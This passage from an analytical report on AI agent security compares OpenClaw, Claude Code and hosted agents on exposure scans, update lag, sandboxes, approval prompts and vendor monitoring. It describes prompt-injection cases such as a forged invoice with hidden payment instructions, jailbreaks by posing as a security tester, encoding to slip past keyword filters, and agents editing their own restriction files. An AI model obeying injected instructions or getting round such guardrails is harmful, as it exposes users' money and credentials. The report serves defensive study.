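Few users seem to have installed the fix. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the installed versions, but the name shown on a control panel gives some indication of its version. The project was renamed OpenClaw within about a day of the fix, so a panel still labelled Clawdbot or Moltbot was probably running older code. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, examined 17,470 panels reachable from the internet on 3 February, and only 8.8% had the new name. The report mistakes the three names for rival versions of the software, but that doesn't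 affect the count.

In *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*, Rao found the new name on 22% of a larger set. This doesn't necessarily mean more people were updating, since new OpenClaw installations also raise the share. Techzine likewise reported that most copies found in scans were older than the fix.

Some people were installing old versions for the first time. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight in which the number of Moltbot copies kept growing after the project had dropped that name. Cruz couldn't explain why. Outdated tutorials and ready-made server images are possible causes, and an advisory aimed at existing users would do little about either.

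Internet scans also miss many of the users this flaw put at risk. Scans cannot detect a copy of OpenClaw that accepts connections only from the same computer, but the malicious page could reach such a copy through the victim's browser.

### Why counts of exposed servers range from 61 to 500,000

Security companies scan the internet for servers running OpenClaw, looking for its control panel or other signs of the program. Their counts of these servers differed widely in the first three months of 2026.

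The highest figure comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who ran a live search during a VentureBeat interview reproduced in nextcoreenews' *500K OpenClaw Instances Expose Enterprise AI Without Kill Switch* (2026). He used Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Censys staff had published an early count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. The risk-rating company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and later found 135,000. The newsletter CyberDesserts published the lowest figure in *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) and tried to reconcile several of the others in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

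| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Copies found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Page titles with the two older names |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | About 17,500 | Page titles with any of the three names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | All distinct copies seen in daily scans of one port |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, later 135,000 | Technical signs of the program in a server's replies |
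| 24 March | Maor, using Censys | Almost 500,000 | Search terms not published |
| 26 March | CyberDesserts, using the search engine Shodan | 61 | Servers that name the program in their reply |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 | Technical signs of the program on four ports |

Some of the spread is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week in January. SecurityScorecard's staff usually see exposure fall after a first scan as people install patches, but OpenClaw's rose because new users were arriving faster, according to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*.

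The searches also differed in the ports they scanned, the period they covered and the unit they counted. Bitsight scanned only OpenClaw's standard port, the numbered channel on which it normally listens, but fewer than half of the copies Hunt.io found were on that port. Bitsight's figure is a running total over thirteen days, so it includes copies that were online only briefly, whereas the other figures are closer to snapshots. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 copies on 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses instead would have given a figure almost a third lower.

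Growth can't explain the differences in the last few rows. CyberDesserts used the same search engine as Maor a week later, and its count was about an eighth of Maor's. Seven out of eight copies are unlikely to have disappeared in a week, so the two searches almost certainly counted different things. CyberDesserts published its search, but Maor's interview doesn't include the one behind the 500,000 figure. That figure is therefore the least reliable of the large ones, although it is probably the best known.

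These totals don't measure how many servers an attacker could take over. Most of the panels Censys found still required a token, but that protection varied in strength, since Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept a one-letter token. An attacker on the internet needs a reachable server with either a weak token or a flaw that bypasses the token. SecurityScorecard estimated that known flaws left about 15,000 of the 135,000 servers it counted, or 11%, open to remote takeover. Its estimates of the share vulnerable in some way range from 35% to 63%, presumably because it kept scanning and the definition changed.

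Bitsight's 30,000 was a count of every exposed copy it could find, made six weeks before the 500,000 figure. VentureBeat's table adds to the confusion by listing the 30,000 beneath the 500,000 as "exposed instances with security risks", which a reader would take to mean the dangerous part of the larger number.

The count fell from 135,000 in February to 63,070 at the end of March, which is encouraging if the two organisations' counts are comparable. But CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes a port disappears from the scan without updating anything. That owner is safer from strangers on the internet but just as vulnerable to the one-click flaw.

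### Old versions that keep coming back

The illustrative calculation assumed that every copy eventually updates and that new copies start with the fix. Measurements of Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own machine, suggest that neither assumption is reliable. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked for a year Ollama servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Each day, about 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, and 26.4% of addresses appeared on only one day.

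The most common version across the year was 0.1.33, a release from 2024, and it was still among the top three in each of the last five months, although with so much turnover old versions should have disappeared quickly. The researchers saw little sign of owners upgrading their servers in place. Ollama isn't an agent platform, and people who leave a server open may be unusually careless, so OpenClaw's users as a whole could well update more reliably. The pattern does match Bitsight's observation about new Moltbot installations.

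Much of this software runs on a few companies' servers, which might make it easier to get fixes installed. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses where it had found OpenClaw, and 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. CyberDesserts traced about half of the 63,070 copies it found to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. These companies could warn their customers or replace an outdated server image, though they don't normally update programs on machines they rent out.

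### Claude Code and the pinned version

Claude Code runs on users' own computers, so Anthropic has to get each fix onto those machines. The program updates itself unless someone turns automatic updates off. Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, reviewed every release from April to early June 2026 and found more than thirty security fixes, which most users received without doing anything.

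The users still running unpatched versions tend to be the cautious ones. Many companies pin a version, meaning they test one release and keep it until they have approved another. Some regulated organisations switch updates off completely. People who installed Claude Code through certain package managers have to update it by hand. A session that stays open for days also keeps running the version it started with, which should be a problem for any agent that works in the background for long periods.

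Thirty fixes in about nine weeks is more than three a week, so a company that holds a version for 30 days would be missing about fourteen of them by the end. These flaws are n-days, meaning they are already fixed and public but can still be exploited in older copies. Attackers as well as customers can learn what was wrong from Anthropic's list of changes.

Some of the fixes repaired the controls that cautious companies rely on most. Administrators can set a policy on which outside tools Claude Code may connect to. Until a release on 28 May, one badly written entry made the program discard the entire policy without warning. A company that had pinned an earlier version to control its agents tightly might have had no working policy.

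Another fix that day left some customers with work to do even if their software had updated itself. Some companies route Claude Code's traffic through their own gateway, and the program could send that gateway an employee's personal Anthropic credential. The update stops new leaks, but if the gateway kept logs, the credential may still be in them. Those companies have to search the old logs and replace any credentials they find.

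Pik writes that the list of changes is the only notice customers get. This seems true of many of these fixes, though Anthropic has published advisories for some Claude Code flaws. Pik knows of no public evidence that attackers have exploited the flaws, and credits Anthropic with documenting its fixes better than its competitors do. Pik's employer, Backslash, sells a tool that finds out which versions a company is running.

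OpenClaw's users had to keep up with a similar stream of fixes without an automatic updater. Suwansathit and colleagues found that 150 more advisories arrived in the second half of February while developers were still merging fixes for the first 73. CyberDesserts lists the releases that repaired the most serious flaws, and a user who updated on 29 January to fix the one-click flaw would have needed five more of them by 12 March. If OpenClaw's users had behaved like the slow group in the example, the average copy would have been about five serious security releases behind at any time.

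OpenClaw's openness doesn't cause this delay, since its maintainers could turn the updater on by default, just as Anthropic could turn its own off. An open project can't stop its users from changing the setting back, but a company that pins Claude Code to one version has much the same freedom.

### One deployment for everyone

When a hosted agent is fixed, no users are left on the old version, because one deployment updates everyone. An open platform can be updated just as quickly if it is hosted. Kilo, for example, could update every copy of OpenClaw it hosts in one operation, while people who run the same code at home still have the old version.

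Customers have to take the vendor's word that a fix has been installed. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that isolate the code an agent runs, each built on an engine that somebody else may maintain. For flaws handled through coordinated disclosure, the engines' developers usually had a fix ready on the day of publication. The delay before the products adopted new engine versions ranged from none to more than 471 days, depending on each product's policy on pinning engine versions.

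E2B comes in self-hosted and hosted versions. The default engine in the self-hosted version was 399 days old, although newer builds existed. Outsiders can't see which engine the hosted version uses, so it may be up to date or just as old. An old engine doesn't necessarily contain a known flaw, but customers who host E2B themselves can at least check.

Updating an agent's harness may not update its sandbox, skills or other components, because each can have its own pinned version. An agent with the latest harness may therefore still run commands in a sandbox from the previous year.

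### What automatic updates cost

Companies often have good reason to delay updates, because an update can break something that worked. On 2 June, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw that could have let a manipulated agent plant commands in a project's settings to run later. Claude Code now asks for approval before it changes certain files, even when the user has told it to accept edits automatically. The fix is sensible, but an overnight job that used to finish unattended could now stop and wait for an answer. A company that pins its version can discover this in a test, while customers of a hosted agent discover it when the job fails and usually can't go back to the old version.

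Automatic updates also let an attacker who takes over the update channel into every machine that updates through it. In late 2025 attackers hijacked developers' accounts and inserted malicious code into several packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The University of Toronto's notice tells OpenClaw users to install the fixed version, but because of this risk it also tells anyone whose software updates through npm to disable automatic downloads and review each package first.

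In the earlier example, suppose attackers publish a malicious release and the developers withdraw it after six hours. In the group where half of the copies update every day, about 15,900 of the 100,000 would have installed it. In the group where half update every 30 days, about 580 would have. On a hosted service, a malicious change that the vendor deployed everywhere would reach all 100,000 customers at once. Vendors can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first and watching for problems, but this leaves the rest exposed to the old flaw for longer.

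Pik suggests that companies set a version floor, which is the oldest release they will allow on any machine. They can still pin a version and test the next one, but when a serious fix comes out, they raise the floor and every machine below it has to update. This way they don't have to install every release on the day it appears. But somebody has to read each changelog and decide which fixes are serious, and PraisonAI's users had less than four hours to do that. A company with a security team can do this for Claude Code or OpenClaw, but a person who runs OpenClaw at home will probably have to choose between trusting every update and falling behind.

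## Guardrails inside the agent and who can switch them off

A guardrail is any technical or contractual limit on what an agent will or can do. Guardrails have to contain the damage from a security flaw until users install a fix, and they are the only protection against prompt injection, which has no fix to install. Technical guardrails run anywhere from the vendor's servers to the user's own laptop, and whoever controls the machine can usually switch them off.

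### From a forged invoice to a payment

Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay the attacker's account and upload the user's saved passwords. An agent may have up to six guardrails to keep it from following them.

Input filters check text before the model reads it. KimiClaw, a hosted agent that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw, blocks messages that contain certain terms, such as the location of a computer's password file. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter and warns that attackers can get past keyword checks by disguising or encoding a command. Claude Code instead uses classifiers, models trained to flag suspicious text.

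The model itself may refuse harmful requests because its developer trains it to recognise them, but the strength of that training varies widely. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attacks against OpenClaw with six models. The agent blocked 39 of them with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with DeepSeek V3.2. In one test, the agent had to summarise a file that contained hidden instructions to send out private data. Claude and Qwen refused to follow the instructions, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed them.

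If the model does request the payment or the upload, the harness checks the request against its permission rules. Staufer and colleagues report that Claude Code can read files by default but needs approval to edit them or run commands, and can write only in the folder where the user started it. OpenClaw users can also confine an agent to one folder. Wang and colleagues found that this limit could fail because the file tools didn't check where a path or link really led.

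The harness can show the user an approval prompt for actions that the rules neither allow nor forbid. An approved command may then run in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs it can reach. The last guardrail restricts outgoing traffic so that the agent can contact only certain sites.

### Approval prompts and inattention

Approval prompts work only if people read them. According to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't mean that 93% of attacks would get through, but someone used to approving harmless requests may not look closely at a harmful one.

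Anthropic has since added an "auto mode" that handles the safer approvals, so people have fewer prompts to read. But Anthropic acknowledges that any defence based on probabilities will miss some attacks.

Shan and colleagues built their own approval layer for OpenClaw that holds back risky actions until a person approves them. With it, the number of blocked attacks rose from 39 to 43 for Claude and from 23 to 31 for GPT 5.3 Codex, but only from 8 to 9 for DeepSeek. The small gain for DeepSeek is odd, because without the layer it had let 39 attacks through, compared with 8 for Claude. Models can respond differently each time, so some of the improvement may just be variation between runs. The researchers left tests with real human approvers for later, so their results don't account for people who approve actions without reading them.

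### Sandboxes and permitted routes

Training and filters make a failure less likely, and a sandbox limits the damage if one still happens. It doesn't rely on the model's judgement or the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that this matters more as agents gain access. The company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which they would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

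Claude Code's sandbox, which the user has to turn on, uses the operating system to restrict which files and sites the agent's shell commands can reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it doesn't cover the agent's own file tools, its hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) or the separate programs that connect it to outside services. The sandbox could therefore stop the agent from uploading the passwords with a shell command, but not from paying the invoice through a connected banking service.

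Limits on outgoing traffic have a similar gap, because an agent needs some routes to stay open. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures on permitted routes. For example, if the user has allowed a file-sharing site, an attacker may be able to receive stolen data there.

Keeping passwords out of the sandbox is safer. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task. The harness or a separate service can hold the password and use it on the agent's behalf. A misled agent could still misuse the account, but it couldn't give the password to anyone else.

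### Willing and unwilling users

The table shows who can change each guardrail in three common situations.

| Guardrail | Where it runs | OpenClaw on the user's own computer | Claude Code on a laptop the employer manages | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Vendor's servers or the harness | User, for any in the harness | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Trained refusals | The model | The model's vendor, or the user if the model is downloaded | Anthropic | OpenAI |
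| Permission rules | The harness | User | User, within limits the employer sets | OpenAI sets the range; user chooses within it |
| Approval prompts | The harness | User | User, within limits the employer sets | OpenAI |
| Sandbox | The machine that runs the commands | User | User or employer | OpenAI |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The sandbox or the network | User | User or employer | OpenAI |

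A guardrail on a machine the user controls protects only users who choose to leave it on. Someone who finds OpenClaw's restrictions annoying can change the settings or delete the relevant code. Closed code makes guardrails harder to bypass, but the computer's owner can still turn on Claude Code's automatic approvals, leave its sandbox off or install a different agent.

A guardrail can stop a user who wants to get around it only if it runs on a machine the user doesn't control. That machine can belong to a vendor, as with ChatGPT Agent, to an employer who keeps the administrator rights to a work laptop, or to a third party such as a bank. If the bank refuses transfers above 200 euros without a second confirmation, the agent can't pay a 240-euro invoice on its own, whichever harness it uses and whichever guardrails its owner has switched off.

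When someone runs OpenClaw with a vendor's model, the vendor's filters and the model's refusals still apply, but the user controls everything after them. A user who runs a downloaded model instead also controls the filters and refusals, and can retrain the model to refuse less. No technical guardrail on that computer will then stop a user who wants to use the agent for fraud.

Prompt injection can make an agent follow an attacker's instructions even when the user wants to keep the guardrails on. An agent that runs with its owner's rights can often edit the file that contains its restrictions. OpenClaw's protected-settings flaw was a failure of this kind. Users therefore need some guardrails that the agent can't change, such as an operating-system sandbox or a separate computer.

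Employers can provide these for open agents. OpenAI runs its in-house persistent agents with Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions and a trusted control plane, a central service that manages the agents from outside. The OpenClaw project is building something similar for other organisations. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most IT departments currently ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and presents the new control plane as a way to allow them. Lin is announcing a product that hasn't reached version 1.0, so nobody can yet say how well it works. But a ban is also a guardrail on machines the employer controls, and the employer can impose it without OpenClaw's cooperation.

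The sharing features in OpenClaw 2.0 are a weaker form of control. An owner can let a colleague read a session, suggest changes or take part. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the developers warn against treating these settings as a security boundary. Even in "incognito" mode, whoever operates the Gateway can watch the work live. People who don't trust each other need separate installations.

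### What 30 products disclose

Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index is the broadest attempt to find out which guardrails agents have. They recorded 45 fields of information on each of 30 products, as of 31 December 2025. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

The researchers found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 products, and no documented guardrails for another nine. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the products. OpenClaw isn't in the index.

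Staufer and colleagues compare products by type and don't give separate results for open and closed ones. A limited comparison is still possible because they name the seven products with a public harness (Alibaba MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n, Codex and WRITER) and the products behind some of their findings.

| Finding | Open harness (7 products) | Closed (23 products) |
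|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with no documented way to stop the agent | 2 | 2 |
| Documented safety tests by outsiders | 1 | 2 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 1 | 3 |
| Known security incidents or reported concerns | 0 | 8 |

These numbers are too small to show that either group is safer. The open products had no incidents at first, but by August 2026 researchers had demonstrated attacks on the coding agents of both Google and OpenAI.

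The type of company seems to explain differences in safety testing and documentation better than the licence does. Codex is the only open product with outside tests or its own safety report, and it comes from a large laboratory that also publishes them for ChatGPT Agent. The best and worst documented products are all closed. The researchers found information on all eight safety topics for Claude Code, but on only one each for Manus and Moonshot's agent. Open and closed products can also share design choices. Neither Browser Use, which is open, nor Perplexity's Comet, which is closed, lets users intervene once a task has started.

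Products for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Seven of the 13 have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents for sales and support, requires approval by default but can also run without it. HubSpot says an outside firm tested the product's defences, but doesn't publish the method or the results. Customers can't see how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will connect to Breeze.

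Some of the nine products without documented sandboxes or other guardrails may well have them, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the products. They marked an entry "none found" when they had no information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A documented sandbox can also fail, as Claude Code's did when its strictest network setting allowed all traffic.

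### OpenClaw's defaults

An agent's documentation describes the guardrails a user can switch on, but someone who installs the agent and starts using it gets the defaults. The people who choose those defaults therefore decide how much protection most users have.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, made one important default safer. Earlier that year, Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly that a misconfigured OpenClaw control panel could let strangers read the agent's entire configuration file, including every password and key it used. The guided setup in version 2.0 stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login, according to Pogorelec, so users no longer need to know about this danger to avoid it.

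The sandbox is still off by default. A user who tested a slightly later version, 2026.9.3, on a Mac found that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-written summary of the test, adds that OpenClaw flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem, but only after the user ran its built-in security check. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) reports that in an earlier test by the same person, the permission setting read "Default (Full Access)". This is one person's experience with a small downloaded model, but it agrees with OpenClaw's documentation.

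To start faster, version 2.0 also keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of recent conversations in the user's browser profile, which is a risk on a shared computer. Akhond and colleagues describe a Reddit report of an OpenClaw installation with an exposed control panel, no sandbox, too little logging and passwords in plain text. These flaws make each other worse. Without a sandbox, a misled agent can search the whole disk for passwords, and with little logging the owner may never find out. Encrypting the passwords would help if someone stole the disk, but much less if the agent could decrypt them itself.

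Claude Code's sandbox is also off until somebody enables it, so this default doesn't separate open platforms from closed ones. But Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command, while OpenClaw doesn't. Developers of both open and closed platforms have a reason to leave a sandbox off, because it blocks some legitimate work. In its own instructions, Anthropic offers to help users "fix what it breaks". Approval prompts also don't suit an agent that watches a mailbox overnight, because it can't wait for somebody to approve each step. A hosted vendor can avoid part of this trade-off by running the agent on a separate virtual computer, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent.

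### The effect of the model and the effect of the harness

If an agent does something dangerous, the model may have been too compliant or the harness too permissive. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five products built on it with 205 harmful instructions, ranging from mapping a network to stealing passwords and destroying files. They ran OpenClaw with two models, including Kimi K2.5, which KimiClaw also uses. Their results can therefore be used to compare two models in the same harness, and two harnesses with the same model.

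| Product | Model | Successful attacks out of 205 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 20% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24% |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41% |

Changing the model in OpenClaw added ten successful attacks, which could be due to chance. Keeping the model but changing the product around it added 34, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

With the same model, KimiClaw carried out 8 of 12 attempts to spread to other computers on the network, while OpenClaw carried out 1. But KimiClaw blocked all 15 attempts to send data out, three of which had worked on OpenClaw. Its keyword filter may have helped, though the researchers didn't test the filter separately. KimiClaw also differs from a home installation of OpenClaw in its settings and its hosted computer, so "the effect of the harness" here means the effect of everything except the model.

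Both products use OpenClaw's public code, so whether that code is open can't explain the gap between them. Hosting doesn't explain it either, since MaxClaw, another hosted version of OpenClaw, had the lowest rate, at 16%. Tencent's QClaw had the highest, at 55%, though it runs on the user's computer and Wang and colleagues describe it as having a security sandbox. MaxClaw and QClaw used other models, so their results mix the effects of the model and the product.

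The model mattered far more in Shan and colleagues' test, where the number of blocked attacks ranged from 8 to 39 out of 47 on a single harness. Part of the reason is that they compared six models instead of two. In their basic test, the harness also only recorded attempts to leave the agent's folder, so stopping them was left to the model. On average the models stopped only 17% of these attempts. A request to read a file looks ordinary, and a model can't always tell from it where the permitted area ends, whereas an operating-system sandbox has that boundary set in advance.

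The two studies also show why a single safety score for an agent means little. OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 blocked 76% of the attacks in one study and 28% in the other. Many of the 205 instructions were requests an administrator might reasonably make, such as listing a computer's network connections, and Wang and colleagues counted compliance as a successful attack. Someone who uses OpenClaw to maintain a server would be annoyed if it refused such requests. A buyer can use these results to compare setups within one study, but not to estimate how often an agent will fail in practice.

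### The case for open guardrails

An organisation that runs an open agent can read the code that enforces a rule, make the rule stricter and test the result. Shan and colleagues did this by adding an approval layer to OpenClaw. Willison complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, but he praises Anthropic for describing its own in detail. When the code is public, customers can get that information from it without waiting for the vendor to publish it.

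A guardrail can fail without any visible sign, as Claude Code's policy on outside tools did. Developers can make similar mistakes in an open harness, but a customer's engineers can look for them before relying on a rule.

Someone still has to examine public code to find its flaws. The code for Claude Code's network sandbox was public, yet the disguised-address flaw lasted for more than five months. A company can also find some failures without source code. It can set a rule against contacting a certain site, tell the agent to contact that site and check whether it gets through. Repeating this test after every update would have exposed the network setting that blocked nothing.

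Isolation is a benefit of self-hosting more than of openness. A company can run either OpenClaw or Claude Code on a separate virtual machine with no access to its main network. With ChatGPT Agent, it has to accept the isolation OpenAI provides and can only limit which accounts the agent may use.

OpenClaw's users already know most of what they should do. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments and sorted them into seven strategies: minimal permissions, isolation, monitoring, checking add-ons, careful handling of passwords, human approval and network limits. A company can assign someone to put these in place and keep employees from undoing them, but a home user has to set them up alone and can undo them all as soon as a restriction becomes inconvenient.

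## What a vendor can enforce from the centre, and what that costs

A vendor that hosts an agent can enforce its rules even on customers who want to break them, because they can't switch off the vendor's monitoring the way people who run an agent at home can switch off its guardrails. The vendor can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong, and a government can order it to do so.

### Powers that come with running the service

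If a fraudster sends the same forged invoice to 5,000 people whose agents watch their mailboxes, each person sees one odd invoice. A vendor that hosts all 5,000 agents can see that they are about to pay the same account, and may recognise the fraud before any victim does. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model can see only their own mailbox.

To find such patterns, a vendor has to keep records of what its customers do. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days when people use Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026 with strong limits on hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that the records help it study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, but admits that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

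A vendor can suspend accounts that it finds misusing its platform. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. They had got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to work for a security company that was testing defences. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

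Identity checks might expose a lie like that, but they are hard to run on a mass-market service. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it blocked everyone. Organisations are easier to check than individuals. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the government allowed named partners to use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later.

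A vendor can also change a safeguard for all its customers at once. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks this technique almost every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Users had nothing to install, but a safeguard that blocks too much also affects everyone. Anthropic says many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

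Finally, a vendor can withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did with both models within hours of the June order.

These powers depend mostly on where the model runs, so the table puts OpenClaw and Claude Code in the same column when both call a vendor's model.

| Power | Hosted agent, such as ChatGPT Agent | OpenClaw or Claude Code calling a vendor's model | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
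|---|---|---|---|
| See use across accounts | What the model reads and writes, and what the agent does | What the model reads and writes | None |
| Verify identity | Yes | Yes, for the account holder | No |
| Suspend a user | Stops the agent | Stops the model; an OpenClaw user can switch to another | No |
| Change a safeguard for everyone | Any safeguard | Filters and the model's refusals | Only in later versions of the model |
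| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | Existing copies keep working |

### Misuse that nobody detects

Vendors' reports on misuse cover only the cases they detected and chose to publish. If a vendor bans 1,000 accounts, it may have caught nearly everyone who was abusing its service or only one in fifty. A rise in bans could mean more abuse or better detection. The reports also rarely show whether banned users gave up, opened new accounts or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

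In the spying campaign, monitoring caught skilled attackers, but only after they had broken into some of their targets. This case provides no evidence about campaigns that Anthropic missed.

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 has a similar weakness. The company wrote that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to harm, but people who use a jailbreak to do harm have no reason to report it. Its better evidence is that government agencies, outside firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expects somebody to find one eventually.

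A vendor could estimate how much misuse it misses by paying testers to misuse accounts without telling the monitoring team. If it published the share it caught, outsiders could judge its monitoring better than they can from the number of accounts it banned, although real attackers may be better at hiding than the testers.

### Open harnesses and the vendor's terms

A vendor can enforce its terms on an open harness without touching the harness's code, because it controls access to the model.

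Many OpenClaw users ran their agents on Claude through a monthly subscription, which cost much less than paying for each request. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic's Pro and Max subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, and the company said it would extend the restriction to all third-party harnesses within weeks. Users could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid separately. The Next Web (2026) reported that some faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that Steinberger, by then working for OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

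Anthropic told customers by email that its capacity was limited and that it needed to put its core products first. One heavy user says in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* that, under the restriction, the assistant would have cost $25 to $50 a day, or roughly $750 to $1,500 a month. A subscription priced for a person typing questions doesn't cover an agent that works all day, so Anthropic's reason is believable. But the restriction also made Claude Code cheaper to use than a rival harness running the same model.

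Customers also had trouble finding out what the rules were. According to Engineer's Codex, Anthropic changed its documentation to ban the use of subscription logins in any other product, then said after an outcry that nothing was changing. Some tools, including NanoClaw, relied on those logins during setup.

By November the rules were clearer. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires developers of other products to use API keys (access keys billed by use). These developers may not offer a Claude subscription login in their own applications or store customers' credentials. A platform may host Claude Code for its users if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in with their own account. Anthropic may enforce these restrictions without notice.

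The ban on storing logins probably helps security as well as Anthropic's business, because every additional company that holds customers' credentials can leak or resell them. The April change did much less for security. OpenClaw users who paid the higher price could give their agents the same permissions as before, and Anthropic could no longer monitor those who switched to a downloaded model.

Even with a paying customer, the vendor's reach stops at the model. OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox remain the user's choice.

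### Where attackers go instead

Suspending a user achieves little if they can get an equally good model elsewhere. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided the best recent evidence of this on 24 November 2026, when it described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using programs that security professionals had built to test defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

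No vendor can suspend an attacker who runs an open-weight model. If an attacker buys access to a closed model through a reseller, the vendor's filters and monitoring still run, but the vendor sees only the reseller's account or a stolen one and doesn't know who is using it. If the vendor bans that account, the reseller can supply another. Better identity checks and limits on sharing credentials could make resale harder, but they wouldn't stop attackers from using open-weight models.

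The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each source, or whether any switched to one after a vendor banned them. Price may have been the main attraction. The finding shows that attackers have alternatives to an ordinary vendor account, but not how many attacks vendors prevent by suspending users. The agency also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. For a company deciding where to spend money, that may matter more than which model the attackers used.

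A hosting company can still have some control over an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, so most people who want to use the model must rent machines or buy access. A company that sells access can monitor and suspend its customers much as Anthropic can. But anyone with enough hardware can host the model, so a customer refused by one host can try another. Smaller models can run on a single computer, so people can use them without a hosting company.

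Central safeguards may sometimes have an indirect effect on open models. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. But the model wasn't especially good at them. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to the American standards agency NIST.

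The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for K3's low hacking scores. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few advanced hacking examples. If that is right, Anthropic's filters weakened a model that the company had no control over. The scores fit this explanation, but they could also mean that Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills.

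### A safeguard built in before release

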